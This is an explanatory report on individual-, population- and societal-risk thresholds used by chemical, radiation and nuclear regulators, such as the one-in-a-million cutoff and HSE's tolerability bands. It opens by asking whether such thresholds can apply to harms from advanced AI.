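# Acceptable individual-risk thresholds and whether they can be applied to harms from advanced AI

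## What an individual-risk threshold is

An individual-risk threshold is a limit on the chance that an activity kills any one person. Regulators of chemicals, radiation and nuclear plants have used such limits for decades to decide when that chance is small enough to allow. Several of them treat a chance of about one in a million as too small to need action. It is still an open question whether such a limit can be applied to advanced AI.

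At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen AI developers promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would count as intolerable. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that companies have since published limits on what a model can do, rather than on the probability that it kills anyone. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, personally estimated a more than 10% chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade, as Franzen reported in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026).

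### Individual, population and societal risk

Individual risk is the added probability that a given activity kills one specified person over a stated time. Population risk is the expected number of deaths among everyone exposed, which equals the average individual risk multiplied by the number of people exposed. Societal risk is the probability that a single event kills many people. An activity can be low on one of these measures and high on another.

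The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faced one such case when it wrote its benzene rule, *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989). It estimated that plants making ethylbenzene and styrene gave a person living at the point of highest concentration a 2 in 100,000 chance of cancer over a lifetime, twenty times the one-in-a-million level EPA was aiming for. But very few people had exposures that high, and EPA, which expected about one case nationwide every 300 years, required no further controls.

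A risk can also be small for each person and still kill many people. Suppose a product exposes 300 million people to a one-in-a-million chance of death each year. No single user has much reason to worry, but about 300 users die every year. EPA left itself room to reject such a risk, writing that the overall risk may be unacceptable if a pollutant reaches enough people, even where the most exposed person faces little danger.

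Societal risk can be high even when individual risk and the expected number of deaths are both low. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of workplace and industrial safety, proposes in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. A hypothetical site might have a 1 in 2,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills exactly 50 people, in a city where each of a million residents is equally likely to be among the dead. The expected toll would be one death every forty years. Each resident's individual risk would be 1 in 40 million a year, a quarter of the risk of death by lightning that HSE gives in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992). The estimated frequency of the accident would still be two and a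 half times HSE's limit.

Road traffic is the opposite case. It killed more than 5,000 people a year in Britain when HSE wrote, mostly a few at a time, so its population risk was high but the chance of any one crash killing hundreds was slight. HSE observed that people take many separate deaths less seriously than one event with a similar toll, partly because a disaster also causes disruption and raises questions about who was responsible. HSE sometimes used "societal risk" more broadly to include lost land, economic damage and political shock as well as deaths. It had no agreed way of combining these, so in practice it used the chance of an accident killing a given number of people.

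### The three bands

HSE first drew up its scheme for nuclear power and later extended it to other industrial hazards. The scheme has an upper and a lower boundary. Above the upper boundary, the tolerable-risk limit, HSE rules out an activity whatever its ordinary benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue the activity. HSE sets this limit at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. Below the lower boundary, a negligible-risk cutoff of 1 in 1 million a year for both groups, HSE does not usually ask for further reductions.

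The tolerable band lies between the boundaries. An activity in this band may go ahead only if the operator has made the risk as low as reasonably practicable. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes the 1949 English court ruling that defined this phrase, in a case against the National Coal Board. Under that ruling, a mine owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner is excused from acting only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared to the sacrifice.

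This duty requires more than an ordinary cost-benefit test. Suppose a safety measure would halve the yearly risk of death for each of 100 workers, from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 4,000. On average it would prevent 0.025 deaths a year. In 2001 HSE's own cost-benefit analyses valued preventing one death at about £1 million, so the measure would be worth £25,000 a year. If it cost £30,000 a year, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the employer would still have to pay for it because £30,000 is not grossly more than £25,000. The duty is also stricter at higher risks. Just under the tolerable-risk limit, HSE expects employers to spend up to the point of gross disproportion, while near the bottom of the band it may not be worth spending anything.

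HSE calls its figures guidelines and says that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work, a twentieth of the rate HSE would call unacceptable for workers. The legal duty to take reasonably practicable precautions continues below the lower figure, and HSE's nuclear guidance describes a yearly risk of one in a million, about the same as the risk of electrocution at home, as "not altogether negligible". Domestic gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in Britain in the late 1990s, but HSE still pursued landlords who skipped cheap safety checks, because their tenants, often young people, were at greater risk than the national average suggested.

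### Ignoring, accepting and forbidding

The bands make it easy to confuse three decisions: ignoring a risk, accepting it for its benefits, and forbidding it.

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, use the example of a medicine to distinguish ignoring a risk from accepting it. A patient may weigh a high risk of side effects and accept it because the expected benefit is large enough. Someone who applies a negligible-risk cutoff (a *de minimis* level) excludes the risk before any weighing, regardless of the benefit. HSE makes a related distinction between tolerating and accepting a risk. To tolerate a risk, in its usage, is to live with it for certain benefits while keeping it under review and reducing it where possible, whereas to accept a risk is to take it "pretty well as it is". Lundgren and Stefánsson's "accepting" is therefore closer to HSE's "tolerating".

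Forbidding a risk has a different justification. HSE bases limits of this sort on equity, the principle that every individual has an unconditional right to some level of protection. If a risk exceeds the limit and nobody can reduce it, benefits to other people do not justify the activity. Below the limit, HSE relies mainly on utility, which means comparing the cost of a precaution with its benefits. One reason HSE gives for not relying on utility alone is that large enough benefits could then justify exposing anyone to any risk.

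A risk of two in a million a year is above HSE's negligible-risk cutoff but far from forbidden. The two are easy to confuse because regulators have attached very different consequences to the same number, as *Why De Minimis?* (Adler, 2007) shows for the United States. Knowing only that a risk is above one in a million is therefore not enough to tell whether a ban, a review or no action will follow. Under the Clean Air Act, EPA must consider tightening an industry's emission standards if its emissions give the most exposed person an added lifetime cancer risk above one in a million. At inactive waste sites, EPA requires no clean-up if the risk is below that figure. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses it as a ceiling when licensing certain food additives that can cause cancer.

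### What the number has to specify

Along with a probability, whoever sets a threshold has to specify which harm it covers, whose risk it measures, which sources it includes, whether it concerns total or added risk, and over what period. The table lists four US thresholds that Adler describes and the British cutoff from HSE. OSHA is the US workplace safety regulator, and the NRC is the US nuclear regulator.

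| Regulator and subject | Harm | Person | Period | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA, cancer-causing air pollutants | Cancer | Most exposed person | Lifetime | 1 in 1 million |
| FDA, cancer-causing food additives | Cancer | Consumer at the 90th percentile | Lifetime | 1 in 1 million |
| OSHA, workplace carcinogens | Cancer | Worker exposed for a whole working life | Lifetime | Substantially below 1 in 1,000 |
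| NRC, reactor accidents | Prompt death | Average person near the plant | Year | 1 in 2 million |
| HSE, industrial risks | Death | Worker or member of the public | Year | 1 in 1 million |

The choice of harm matters even among deaths. HSE estimates that a fatal cancer caused by radiation typically shortens life by about 15 years and a fatal accident by about 35, so it suggests that one could count the cancer death as 15/35, or about 0.43, of an accidental death. Near chemical plants, HSE often calculates the chance that a person receives a "dangerous dose" rather than the chance of death.

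An individual-risk threshold must specify whose risk it limits. HSE gives the example of hang-gliding, where a national average of one death in twenty million would be meaningless because almost nobody hang-glides. Regulators therefore often calculate the risk to the most exposed person, who may be hypothetical. EPA's hypothetical person breathes the highest modelled concentration of a pollutant 24 hours a day for 70 years. Using a hypothetical person also prevents an employer from meeting the limit by replacing workers before any of them is exposed for long. However, HSE reports the objection that limits built to protect every individual often rest on unrealistic worst cases and so overstate the danger.

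A threshold also has to specify which sources of risk it covers. HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for the public applies to any single large plant. Suppose someone lives within reach of a hundred separate hazards, each imposing a risk of one in a million a year. Each hazard is at the negligible-risk cutoff, but the person's combined risk is 1 in 10,000 a year, as much as HSE would tolerate from one plant. HSE saw the same difficulty with reactors, where the risk from all the plants together matters as well as the risk from each.

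Thresholds of this size can only sensibly apply to added risk. In Adler's example, a man has a 0.01 probability of getting cancer without exposure to some toxin and a 0.0101 probability with it, so the toxin adds a risk of 1 in 10,000. His risk without exposure is already a hundred times larger than that and would exceed any threshold of this size. The total risk of death would exceed it too, since HSE puts the background risk from all causes at about one in a hundred a year, averaged over a lifetime.

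The time period is the easiest part of a threshold to overlook. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a US aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing, alongside British nuclear limits stated per plant-year. Comparing the two requires knowing how many hours aircraft fly and how many people each failure would kill. Converting between a year and a lifetime is simpler. For a small and constant risk, the lifetime figure is the yearly figure times the number of years. One in a million over a 70-year life is therefore one in 70 million a year. One in a million a year adds up to 70 in a million over the same life, or about 1 in 14,000. A lifetime limit of one in a million is thus 70 times stricter than a yearly limit of one in a million.

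Spreading a risk evenly over the years is a simplification. A radiation worker's added risk of death is close to zero for the first 10 to 20 years and peaks well after the exposure has ended, so HSE averages it over the working years to compare it with the risk of accidents.

Converting lifetime risk to annual risk also changes how the American and British figures compare. EPA's benchmark for the upper end of acceptable risk to the most exposed person is 1 in 10,000 over a lifetime, which looks a hundred times laxer than HSE's negligible-risk cutoff of 1 in a million a year. Spread over 70 years, EPA's figure is about 1.4 in a million a year, almost the same as HSE's. The match is rough, since EPA counts cancers and HSE counts deaths. Even so, EPA begins to presume that a risk is too high at close to the level where HSE usually stops asking for reductions.

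## How chemical regulators came to treat one in a million as negligible

American regulators first used the one-in-a-million figure to decide how much of a cancer-causing cattle drug could remain in beef. Congress had told them to allow none, but by the early 1970s chemists' instruments had become so sensitive that nobody could follow that instruction literally.

### The ban and the problem of "no residue"

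In 1958 Congress added the Delaney Clause to US food law. Under the clause, a food additive that causes cancer in people or animals who eat it cannot count as safe, however small the dose. Congress made the rule this strict because no safe dose was known. Rodricks (2019), a former FDA scientist, recalls in *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington* that the health secretary had given Congress a National Cancer Institute statement that nobody could yet tell how much or how little of a carcinogen it takes to cause cancer in a person.

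Cooper, who was FDA's chief counsel from 1977 to 1979, describes three such clauses in *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* (1985), covering food additives, colour additives and animal drugs. In the 1960s Congress made an exception that let farmers give livestock a carcinogenic drug if an FDA-approved method found "no residue" of it in the meat, milk or eggs. The exception mattered most for diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen that made cattle grow faster. In the early 1970s doctors linked DES to vaginal cancer in young women whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy.

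A chemical test that finds no residue shows only that any residue is below the smallest amount the test can detect. That detection limit became the safety standard in practice, and Rodricks thought the results made no sense. The FDA might allow more of a potent carcinogen than of a weak one because the potent one was harder to detect.

The standard also tightened whenever chemists improved their instruments. FDA had based its limit for aflatoxin, a carcinogenic mould toxin found in peanuts, on what chemists could detect. By 1972 they could detect it at a tenth of that limit, and enforcing that lower level would have meant discarding a very large share of some crops. By the 1980s, according to the National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, chemists could detect some hazardous substances at parts per trillion.

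### From one in 100 million to one in a million

In 1959 the health secretary advised Americans not to buy cranberries because some contained traces of a carcinogenic weedkiller. His department then asked the National Cancer Institute which doses of such substances were safe. Two of the institute's scientists, Mantel and Bryan (1961), replied in *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents* that no experiment could prove absolute safety, so somebody first had to define a permissible risk. They defined "virtual safety" as a 1 in 100 million chance of cancer, but called the figure arbitrary and added that others could choose differently. Mantel later said "We just pulled it out of a hat", according to Kelly (1991) in *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*.

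On 19 July 1973, FDA proposed using their method and their risk limit of 1 in 100 million. In a revised rule of 22 February 1977, it raised the permitted lifetime risk a hundredfold, to 1 in 1 million. For comparison, FDA noted that about 1 in 4,000 Americans died in motor accidents each year. Over a 70-year life, that is a risk of roughly 1 in 57, about 17,500 times the cancer risk that FDA was proposing to disregard.

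FDA explained the change in a notice of 20 March 1979, which *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings* quotes. It had found 1 in 100 million "unduly limiting", with no substantial gain to public health. It wrote that the right level should not significantly increase human cancer risk but should otherwise be as high as possible, so that companies could use the drugs and additives Congress meant to permit. Outside suggestions had ranged from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100 million. FDA admitted that it was difficult to choose between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10,000, a risk a hundred times higher, and it made a policy choice to take the stricter figure.

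Later accounts are imprecise about the dates. Rodricks credits the figure to Peter Barton Hutt, FDA's general counsel, and remembers Hutt pairing it with a linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk is proportional to dose, however small the dose. But in February 1977 FDA was still applying the figure to Mantel and Bryan's calculation, so the linear model entered the rule later. The National Academies' *Review of Acceptable Cancer Risk Levels* cites the 1979 notice for the move to one in a million, which FDA had made in 1977. FDA proposed new versions of the rule in 1979 and 1985 and issued the lasting one on 31 December 1987, as *Sponsored Compounds in Food-Producing Animals* (1987). By then it could point to a "clear consensus" that risks of about one in a million were insignificant, though there was less agreement about higher risks.

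The new rule reversed the old procedure: FDA first calculates the drug concentration that would give a one-in-a-million lifetime risk, and the company must then supply a test sensitive enough to detect it. If the test finds nothing, FDA treats the meat as having "no residue", although a smaller amount may be there. DES did not meet this requirement. At hearings in 1979, scientists hired by the industry argued that beef and the people who eat it already contain natural oestrogens, so a trace more was harmless. FDA judged their evidence inadequate, calculated that detectable residues carried far more than a negligible risk, and banned the drug in livestock that year.

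### How to calculate a cancer risk from animal data

The example below follows FDA's 1987 method for an imaginary cattle drug. All its numbers are hypothetical.

Researchers feed groups of rats different concentrations of the drug throughout their lives and count the tumours. According to Rodricks, such experiments typically detect only added risks of about 1 in 10 or more. A statistician therefore fits a curve to the results to estimate the concentration that would give tumours to an extra 1% of rats, say 10 parts per million of their feed. To allow for chance in the tumour counts, the statistician then takes the upper 95% confidence limit on the risk at that concentration, say 2%.

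The next step is to draw a straight line from that point down to zero dose and zero risk. This is the linear no-threshold model, and the slope of the line gives the risk for each unit of exposure:

slope = 0.02 ÷ 10 = 0.002 per part per million in the diet

A risk of one in a million then corresponds to 0.000001 ÷ 0.002 = 0.0005 parts per million, or 0.5 parts per billion, of everything a person eats.

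The last ingredient is an assumed exposure. Suppose that beef makes up a fifth of someone's diet for life and contains 10 parts per billion of the drug. The diet as a whole then contains 2 parts per billion, or 0.002 parts per million. If people are as sensitive as rats, the person's added lifetime risk is:

0.002 × 0.002 = 0.000004, or four in a million

To meet FDA's cutoff, the residue in beef would have to fall to a quarter of its level, 2.5 parts per billion.

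The calculation's weak point is the straight line, which in this example runs from 10 parts per million down to a concentration 20,000 times lower, where no experiment could check it. Rodricks recalls that several other curves fitted the animal data of the 1970s equally well, and that some gave very different risks at low doses. FDA preferred the straight line because it was more likely than Mantel and Bryan's curve to overstate the risk. If the drug causes no cancer below some threshold dose, the true risk from the beef could be zero. The calculation can also understate the risk if people, or some of them, are more sensitive than rats.

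"One in a million" here is therefore a cautious upper estimate, whereas HSE's accident rates come from counting deaths. The true risk can be far lower than the estimate. FDA's estimate for the sweetener saccharin was 1,200 cancer deaths a year, but the agency said the actual number lay somewhere between zero and 1,200.

Some government scientists thought estimates of cancer risk were too uncertain to regulate by. Umberto Saffiotti of the National Cancer Institute wrote in 1977 that no existing method could reliably predict human cancer rates from animal studies alone. Rodricks accepted most such criticisms but replied that regulators who refuse to estimate risk still have to set some limit on exposure, and do so without knowing how much danger remains. That is a good argument against setting limits by what can be detected or what technology can achieve. But it does not make the estimates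 more accurate, and a cutoff as precise as one in a million can easily make them seem so.

### The benzene decision and workplace risk

Eula Bingham, who ran OSHA in the late 1970s, wanted to regulate carcinogens without estimating their risk. Once scientists had shown that a substance caused cancer, OSHA would require employers to reduce exposure as far as technology allowed, with some regard to cost. She told Rodricks that she feared a common federal method of estimating risk would undermine this policy.

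In 1980 (Rodricks gives the year as 1981), the Supreme Court ruled on OSHA's limit for benzene, an industrial chemical that causes cancer. OSHA had tightened the limit without asking whether existing exposures were dangerous enough to matter. *If Cumulative Risk Assessment Is the Answer, What Is the Question?* recounts that the court struck the new limit down and held that OSHA could regulate only after finding a "significant" risk of harm. The ruling gave every agency a strong reason to start calculating risks.

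The court suggested, without fixing a number, that a 1 in 1,000 lifetime risk of cancer at work was significant and that OSHA should compare such risks with the ordinary dangers of employment. According to figures for 1984 in the National Academies' review, the average employee of a private company with at least 11 workers had a 2.9 in 1,000 chance of dying from work over a 45-year career. The chance was 0.9 to 1.8 in 1,000 in service jobs and 7.6 to 18.6 in 1,000 in high-hazard jobs such as mining.

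OSHA has since not regulated workplace carcinogens below a risk of 1 in 1,000, largely because it considers lower levels technically unachievable. Many of its limits leave workers with far more risk than that. The review puts the remaining lifetime cancer risk at 5 to 16 in 1,000 for benzene and 39 in 1,000 for acrylonitrile, a chemical used to make plastics. OSHA calls such risks acceptable but does not claim they are insignificant. Feasibility seems to be the main reason its level is a thousand times higher than the one for beef. Part of the defence is that workers are paid and so may agree to more risk than people who get nothing in return, but that hardly explains so large a gap.

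### Air pollution and waste sites

EPA had to choose its own numbers after losing a case under the Clean Air Act in 1987. Under the air-toxics policy it set out in the 1989 benzene rule, EPA starts from an upper benchmark of about 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person, then tries to bring as many people as possible to a lifetime risk of no more than one in a million. The one-in-a-million figure is a goal that EPA can give up, as it did for the ethylbenzene and styrene plants. EPA has repeatedly refused to adopt a single cutoff for all its programmes.

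EPA uses a range of acceptable risks for abandoned waste sites, which it cleans up under the Superfund law. A 1986 manual recommended reducing the lifetime cancer risk to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million. A 1990 regulation narrowed the range to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1 million. Officials start from 1 in 1 million, which the regulation calls a "point of departure", and can accept a higher risk if conditions at the site justify it.

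Kelly, a toxicology consultant, argued in 1991 that this history rested on a mistake. The FDA had chosen one in a million as "essentially zero", a level below which it would not examine a risk further. Other agencies then treated the same number as the most risk anyone should have to bear. She compared this to deciding that a car moving at one mile per hour is practically stationary, and then making one mile per hour the motorway speed limit.

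Kelly was right that regulators had come to use the number for a different purpose, and at waste sites this could be very expensive. But its original meaning was less clear than she made it sound. FDA itself wrote of "the acceptable risk level" when it defended the figure in 1979. Her claim that regulators had not applied it to air pollution also overlooks EPA's 1989 policy. On her own account, the 1990 regulation let officials accept a risk a hundred times higher than one in a million, so the strict clean-ups she objected to were often chosen locally.

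### What agencies did in 132 decisions

In *Cancer risk management* (*Environmental Science & Technology*, 1987), Travis, Richter and colleagues examined which risks agencies acted on, something written policies do not show. They collected 132 federal decisions for which an agency had estimated the cancer risk before deciding whether to regulate. They used official notices and supporting documents to record the lifetime risk to the most exposed person, the number of people exposed and the expected number of cancers. They left the agencies' figures unchanged because they wanted to know how officials responded to those estimates.

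The expected number of deaths predicted agencies' decisions better than the number of people exposed, which was a poor predictor. When few deaths were likely, agencies always acted on individual risks above about 4 in 1,000 and never on risks below 1 in 10,000. Both levels fell as the expected number of deaths grew. For exposures across the whole US population, agencies always acted on risks above about 3 in 10,000 and never on risks below 1 in 1 million. Between the two levels, the decision depended mainly on cost. Agencies regulated if saving a life would cost less than $2 million, and otherwise did not.

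One case involved plants that process phosphorus ore and release natural radioactivity. The most exposed person had about a 1 in 1,000 lifetime risk of cancer, but so few people lived near the plants that EPA expected much less than one death a year. The agency declined to regulate, writing that the individual risk alone "might well have led to a decision to regulate".

This sliding scale protects each person better when many are exposed, but it does not equalise the number of deaths. An agency following it would have ignored a one-in-a-million lifetime cancer risk to all 230 million Americans of the time, which would cause about 230 cancers, or roughly three a year. It would also have ignored a lifetime risk of 1 in 10,000 to 10,000 people living near a factory, which would cause about one case in 70 years.

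Only six of the decisions in the study's population comparison came before 1980, and most of the rest date from Ronald Reagan's presidency. Before then, Travis and colleagues write, agencies generally agreed on one in a million as the negligible level regardless of how many people were exposed. All the decisions that raised that level to 1 in 10,000 for small populations came after 1983. Nearly a third of the population risk estimates were crude, because agencies had multiplied the highest individual risk by the number of people exposed.

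Kelly nevertheless cited the study as evidence that the government's real standard was about 1 in 10,000, but that figure fits only the cases with few expected deaths. The National Academies' review states that EPA almost always regulates risks above 1 in 10,000, but it also lists zinc-oxide plants and lead smelters where EPA let someone face a risk of 3 in 1,000. A follow-up study by Travis and a colleague in 1988 found that, after regulation, 70% of the carcinogens they examined still posed a lifetime risk above one in a million, and 30% posed a risk above 1 in 10,000.

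### Hundreds of chemicals at once

All these cutoffs apply to one chemical or one source at a time. The same chemical may reach a person through air, water and food, but the National Academies considered this a minor problem. One or two routes usually dominate, so the total risk is unlikely to be more than several times the risk from the largest route, and that difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates.

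They were more troubled by the number of different chemicals, whose small risks add up like those of neighbouring hazards. If drinking water contained 300 carcinogens, each with a risk of 1 in 10 million a year, their combined risk over a 70-year life would be about 2 in 1,000, twice the level that the Supreme Court suggested was significant for workers. This sum assumes that the chemicals do not affect one another, and the total would be higher if some made others more potent. However, adding up 300 cautious upper estimates overstates the total.

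FDA responded by setting a very strict cutoff for each substance, so that the combined risk from many of them would still be small. People who proposed negligible levels for radiation could choose higher ones because there are fewer sources. FDA's approach works only while the number of substances stays within what the regulator assumed. The alternative is to limit the combined risk from, for example, everything in drinking water or everything that one factory releases. Someone then has to divide the allowance between chemicals, and a new factory's neighbours may have already used it up.

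Neither method deals with places where many sources are close together. In the 1980s community health advocates began asking EPA to assess polluted neighbourhoods as a whole, including their poverty, existing illnesses and surrounding industries. According to *Mixture toxicity, cumulative risk, and environmental justice in United States federal policy*, EPA never did so. William Ruckelshaus, who twice led the agency, considered this a weakness and called for legislation to add such assessments to its duties.

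### Which rules still stand

FDA and EPA both tried to extend the negligible-risk cutoff to substances that the Delaney Clause banned outright. In 1980 FDA approved lead acetate, an animal carcinogen, for use in hair dye, partly because the estimated lifetime risk was well below one in a million. By 1985 the agency was prepared to ignore small risks from colour additives that people swallow. Cooper thought this might be good policy but believed only Congress could properly decide it, and he warned that the courts might overrule FDA. An appeals court did in 1987, in *Public Citizen v. Young*. EPA tried a similar exception for pesticides in 1988 and also lost in court, as *Two Decades of Enhancing Children's Environmental Health Protection* describes.

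Congress changed pesticide law in 1996. Turner (2011) describes the result as a one-in-a-million limit on the cancer risk from pesticide residues in both raw and processed food. This limit was looser than the old ban for processed food and stricter than the earlier rules for raw crops.

FDA's rule for livestock drugs survived because it defined "no residue" under an exception that Congress had written, rather than relying on an exception for negligible risks. As of 17 August 2026, *Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds Used in Food-Producing Animals* (1987), in the Code of Federal Regulations, still sets the cutoff at a lifetime risk of 1 in 1 million, calculated from test animals.

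Adler listed the air, waste-site and workplace cutoffs as current in 2007, but some are harder to change than others. The one-in-a-million trigger for reviewing air-pollution standards is in the Clean Air Act, so Congress would have to amend the Act to remove it. EPA wrote the waste-site range into its own regulations and could revise it through ordinary rulemaking. OSHA's 1-in-1,000 cutoff is a working practice that grew out of the benzene decision, and OSHA could use a different cutoff as long as the agency still showed that the risk was significant.

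## How radiation and nuclear regulators set their limits

American food regulators started from a ban on anything that causes cancer and looked for a level at which they could relax it. Radiation regulators could not start from a ban, because everyone receives radiation from rocks, food, outer space and their own bodies. Natural sources give a resident of Washington, DC, about 3 millisieverts (mSv) a year, mostly from radon gas, according to a policy statement by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 1990). The sievert is a unit of radiation dose, weighted for the type of radiation and the organs it reaches. A millisievert is a thousandth of a sievert and a microsievert (µSv) is a millionth. Regulators had to decide how much radiation a person may receive on top of this natural background.

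### Principles and dose limits

Most countries follow the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body of specialists whose system has three principles. The NRC sets them out in a rule it proposed in July 2026. Justification means a decision to expose people to radiation must do more good than harm. Optimisation means keeping doses, the chance of exposure and the number of people exposed as low as reasonably achievable, after allowing for economic and social factors. Americans call this duty ALARA, and it closely resembles Britain's "as low as reasonably practicable". Limitation means no one's dose may exceed a fixed limit, even if the activity is worthwhile overall and the operator has taken every reasonable precaution.

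ICRP's limit for the public is 1 mSv a year, not counting natural background or medical treatment. The older American limit was 5 mSv, a tenth of the 50 mSv allowed for workers. In *Science and Its Limits*, the physicist Alvin Weinberg cites that factor of ten as a matter of tradition that science cannot settle. The NRC adopted ICRP's figure in 1991, and a 1994 Federal Register notice proposed the same change to the guidance for all federal agencies. ICRP also cut its limit for workers to an average of 20 mSv a year, but the NRC kept its limit at 50.

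International safety standards let regulators exempt a radiation source from control if it exposes no one to more than about 10 µSv a year, a hundredth of the dose limit for the public.

### What the doses mean as risks

ICRP puts the added risk of fatal cancer at roughly 5% per sievert. On the linear no-threshold model, someone who receives the full public limit therefore has an added risk of:

0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005 a year, or 1 in 20,000

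Over 70 years that comes to 0.0035, or about 1 in 290. For the exemption level the sum is:

0.00001 × 0.05 = 0.0000005 a year, or 1 in 2 million

Over 70 years, the dose that radiation regulators treat as trivial carries a risk of 35 in a million, which is 35 times the lifetime risk that the FDA treats as negligible in beef. To match the FDA, radiation regulators could exempt only doses below about 0.3 µSv a year. For comparison, a return flight across the United States gives a passenger about 50 µSv.

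The table compares these levels with the British limits and the FDA's cutoff. The risks for the two radiation levels and the doses in the other rows are calculated at 5% per sievert, not measured. The calculations don't account for the differences between an accidental death, a fatal cancer and (for the FDA) any cancer.

| Level | Dose per year | Risk per year | Risk over 70 years |
|---|---|---|---|
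| HSE tolerable-risk limit for the public | 2 mSv | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 140 |
| ICRP limit for the public | 1 mSv | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 290 |
| HSE negligible-risk cutoff | 20 µSv | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 14,000 |
| International exemption level | 10 µSv | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 29,000 |
| FDA cutoff for livestock drugs | 0.3 µSv | 1 in 70 million | 1 in 1 million |

HSE's "one in a million" a year is thus close to the radiation exemption level and far from the FDA's lifetime figure. HSE's limit for workers, 1 in 1,000 a year, also agrees with the international limit, since it corresponds to 20 mSv. An American worker who received the maximum 50 mSv every year would have a yearly risk of 1 in 400, two and a half times the level HSE calls unacceptable.

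All these risks are extrapolations. At doses above about 100 mSv, cancer deaths among survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan rise in proportion to dose. Below that, the effect is too small to distinguish from the background rate, since about a fifth of Americans die of solid cancers anyway. ICRP describes the support for the linear model from such studies as "considerable, although not decisive". A year's dose at the exemption level is 10,000 times smaller than the lowest dose at which the survivors' data show a clear trend.

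Radiation specialists accepted a higher trivial level than chemical regulators partly because they expected fewer separate sources and partly because of natural background radiation. In 1978, Weinberg and a colleague proposed that regulators ignore any man-made dose that is small compared with the natural one, and suggested a cutoff of about 0.2 mSv a year, roughly the amount by which background varies from place to place. They reasoned that the natural dose cannot be very harmful because humanity has survived it. The NRC similarly argued that people move from Washington to Denver without seeming to care that background there is 0.6 to 0.7 mSv a year higher.

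These comparisons show that a small extra dose adds little to a person's overall risk, but not that it is harmless. Under the linear model, background radiation of 3 mSv a year would kill about 1 person in 100 over a lifetime, which a species can easily survive. People who move to Denver choose to do so, and many have probably never heard of the extra radiation there.

### Adding up tiny doses

Collective dose is the sum of the doses that everyone receives from a source, measured in person-sieverts. It is the radiation equivalent of population risk. If a million people each receive 10 µSv a year, the collective dose is 10 person-sieverts a year. At 0.05 deaths per person-sievert, the linear model predicts 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 deaths a year.

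ICRP intends collective dose for comparing precautions, such as deciding whether thicker shielding would save enough dose to justify its price. Its 2007 recommendations warn against using collective dose to predict cancer deaths from trivial doses to very large populations. The 5% coefficient is least certain at such doses, and a single total does not show who receives the radiation or when. For a similar reason, the NRC chose in 1990 to leave doses below 1 µSv a year out of its totals, because including them would suggest more precision than anyone had.

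This is a good reason to distrust a precise death toll, but not to assume that the toll is zero. If the linear model is correct, the sum gives the right expected number of deaths however small each person's share is. If the model is wrong, the true number could be lower or higher, as a National Academies committee pointed out in a passage that the NRC quoted. Leaving out tiny doses, as the NRC does, could also omit a large total dose. If a product gave each of 250 million Americans 0.9 µSv a year, its recorded collective dose would be zero, while the linear model would predict about 11 deaths a year.

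The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation was cautious for a different reason. It noted that when the collective dose is only a few person-sieverts, the most likely outcome is that nobody dies. That is true of a single source, but twenty sources of 3 person-sieverts each would still be expected to cause about three deaths a year.

### "Below regulatory concern"

The NRC tried to turn these ideas into a general policy on 3 July 1990. Congress had asked it in 1985 for a procedure to exempt slightly radioactive waste from its rules. The Roanoke Times reported that this waste included workers' clothing, medical tracers and bedding from laboratory animals' cages. The new policy went beyond Congress's request by also covering consumer products, recycled metal and the clean-up of old nuclear sites.

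To qualify, a practice had to meet two criteria. The average dose in the most exposed group had to be below 0.1 mSv a year, or below 10 µSv a year if the practice would spread radioactive material widely, as consumer products do. The collective dose also had to be below 10 person-sieverts a year, a limit that a practice giving people 10 µSv each would reach at a million people. Without the collective limit, a practice could have given that dose to every American. The NRC could still exempt practices that did not meet both criteria, but it would have to examine each case in more detail.

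The NRC's point was that its staff and the companies it regulated could do more good by working on larger risks. It said it was not claiming that such doses were safe. Whipple (1987), in *De Minimis Risk*, records the same distinction at the EPA, whose radiation office preferred the phrase "below regulatory concern" because it describes an agency's priorities. Calling a risk *de minimis* instead means judging that society need not care about it.

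The figures were lenient by the standards of chemical regulation. The NRC calculated that 0.1 mSv a year for life adds a fatal cancer risk of 3.5 in 10,000, which is 350 times a one-in-a-million risk. According to a critique published by the Federation of American Scientists, the risk from this dose was 500 times the level used by other federal agencies, and a practice at the collective limit could kill one person every two years by the NRC's own risk coefficient.

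Curtiss, one of the NRC's commissioners, supported the individual criteria but objected to the collective one. The collective limit was ten times the level the International Atomic Energy Agency recommended, and ten times the public's collective dose from the routine releases of all US reactors in 1986. He thought it reasonable to expect that the NRC would exempt fifteen practices near the limit, and together these would cause 5 to 10 cases of serious harm a year.

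Curtiss also criticised the NRC's decision not to ask whether an exempted practice brought any benefit to society. The majority thought society, not a regulator, should answer this question, yet it reserved the right to refuse products meant mainly for children. Curtiss replied that the NRC might then reject radioactive pacifiers but approve a product for the general public that exposed more children. His last objection was that the policy would have stopped states from requiring licensed disposal for waste that the NRC had exempted. He argued that it made no sense for the NRC to call a risk too small for it to regulate and also insist on how a state should handle it.

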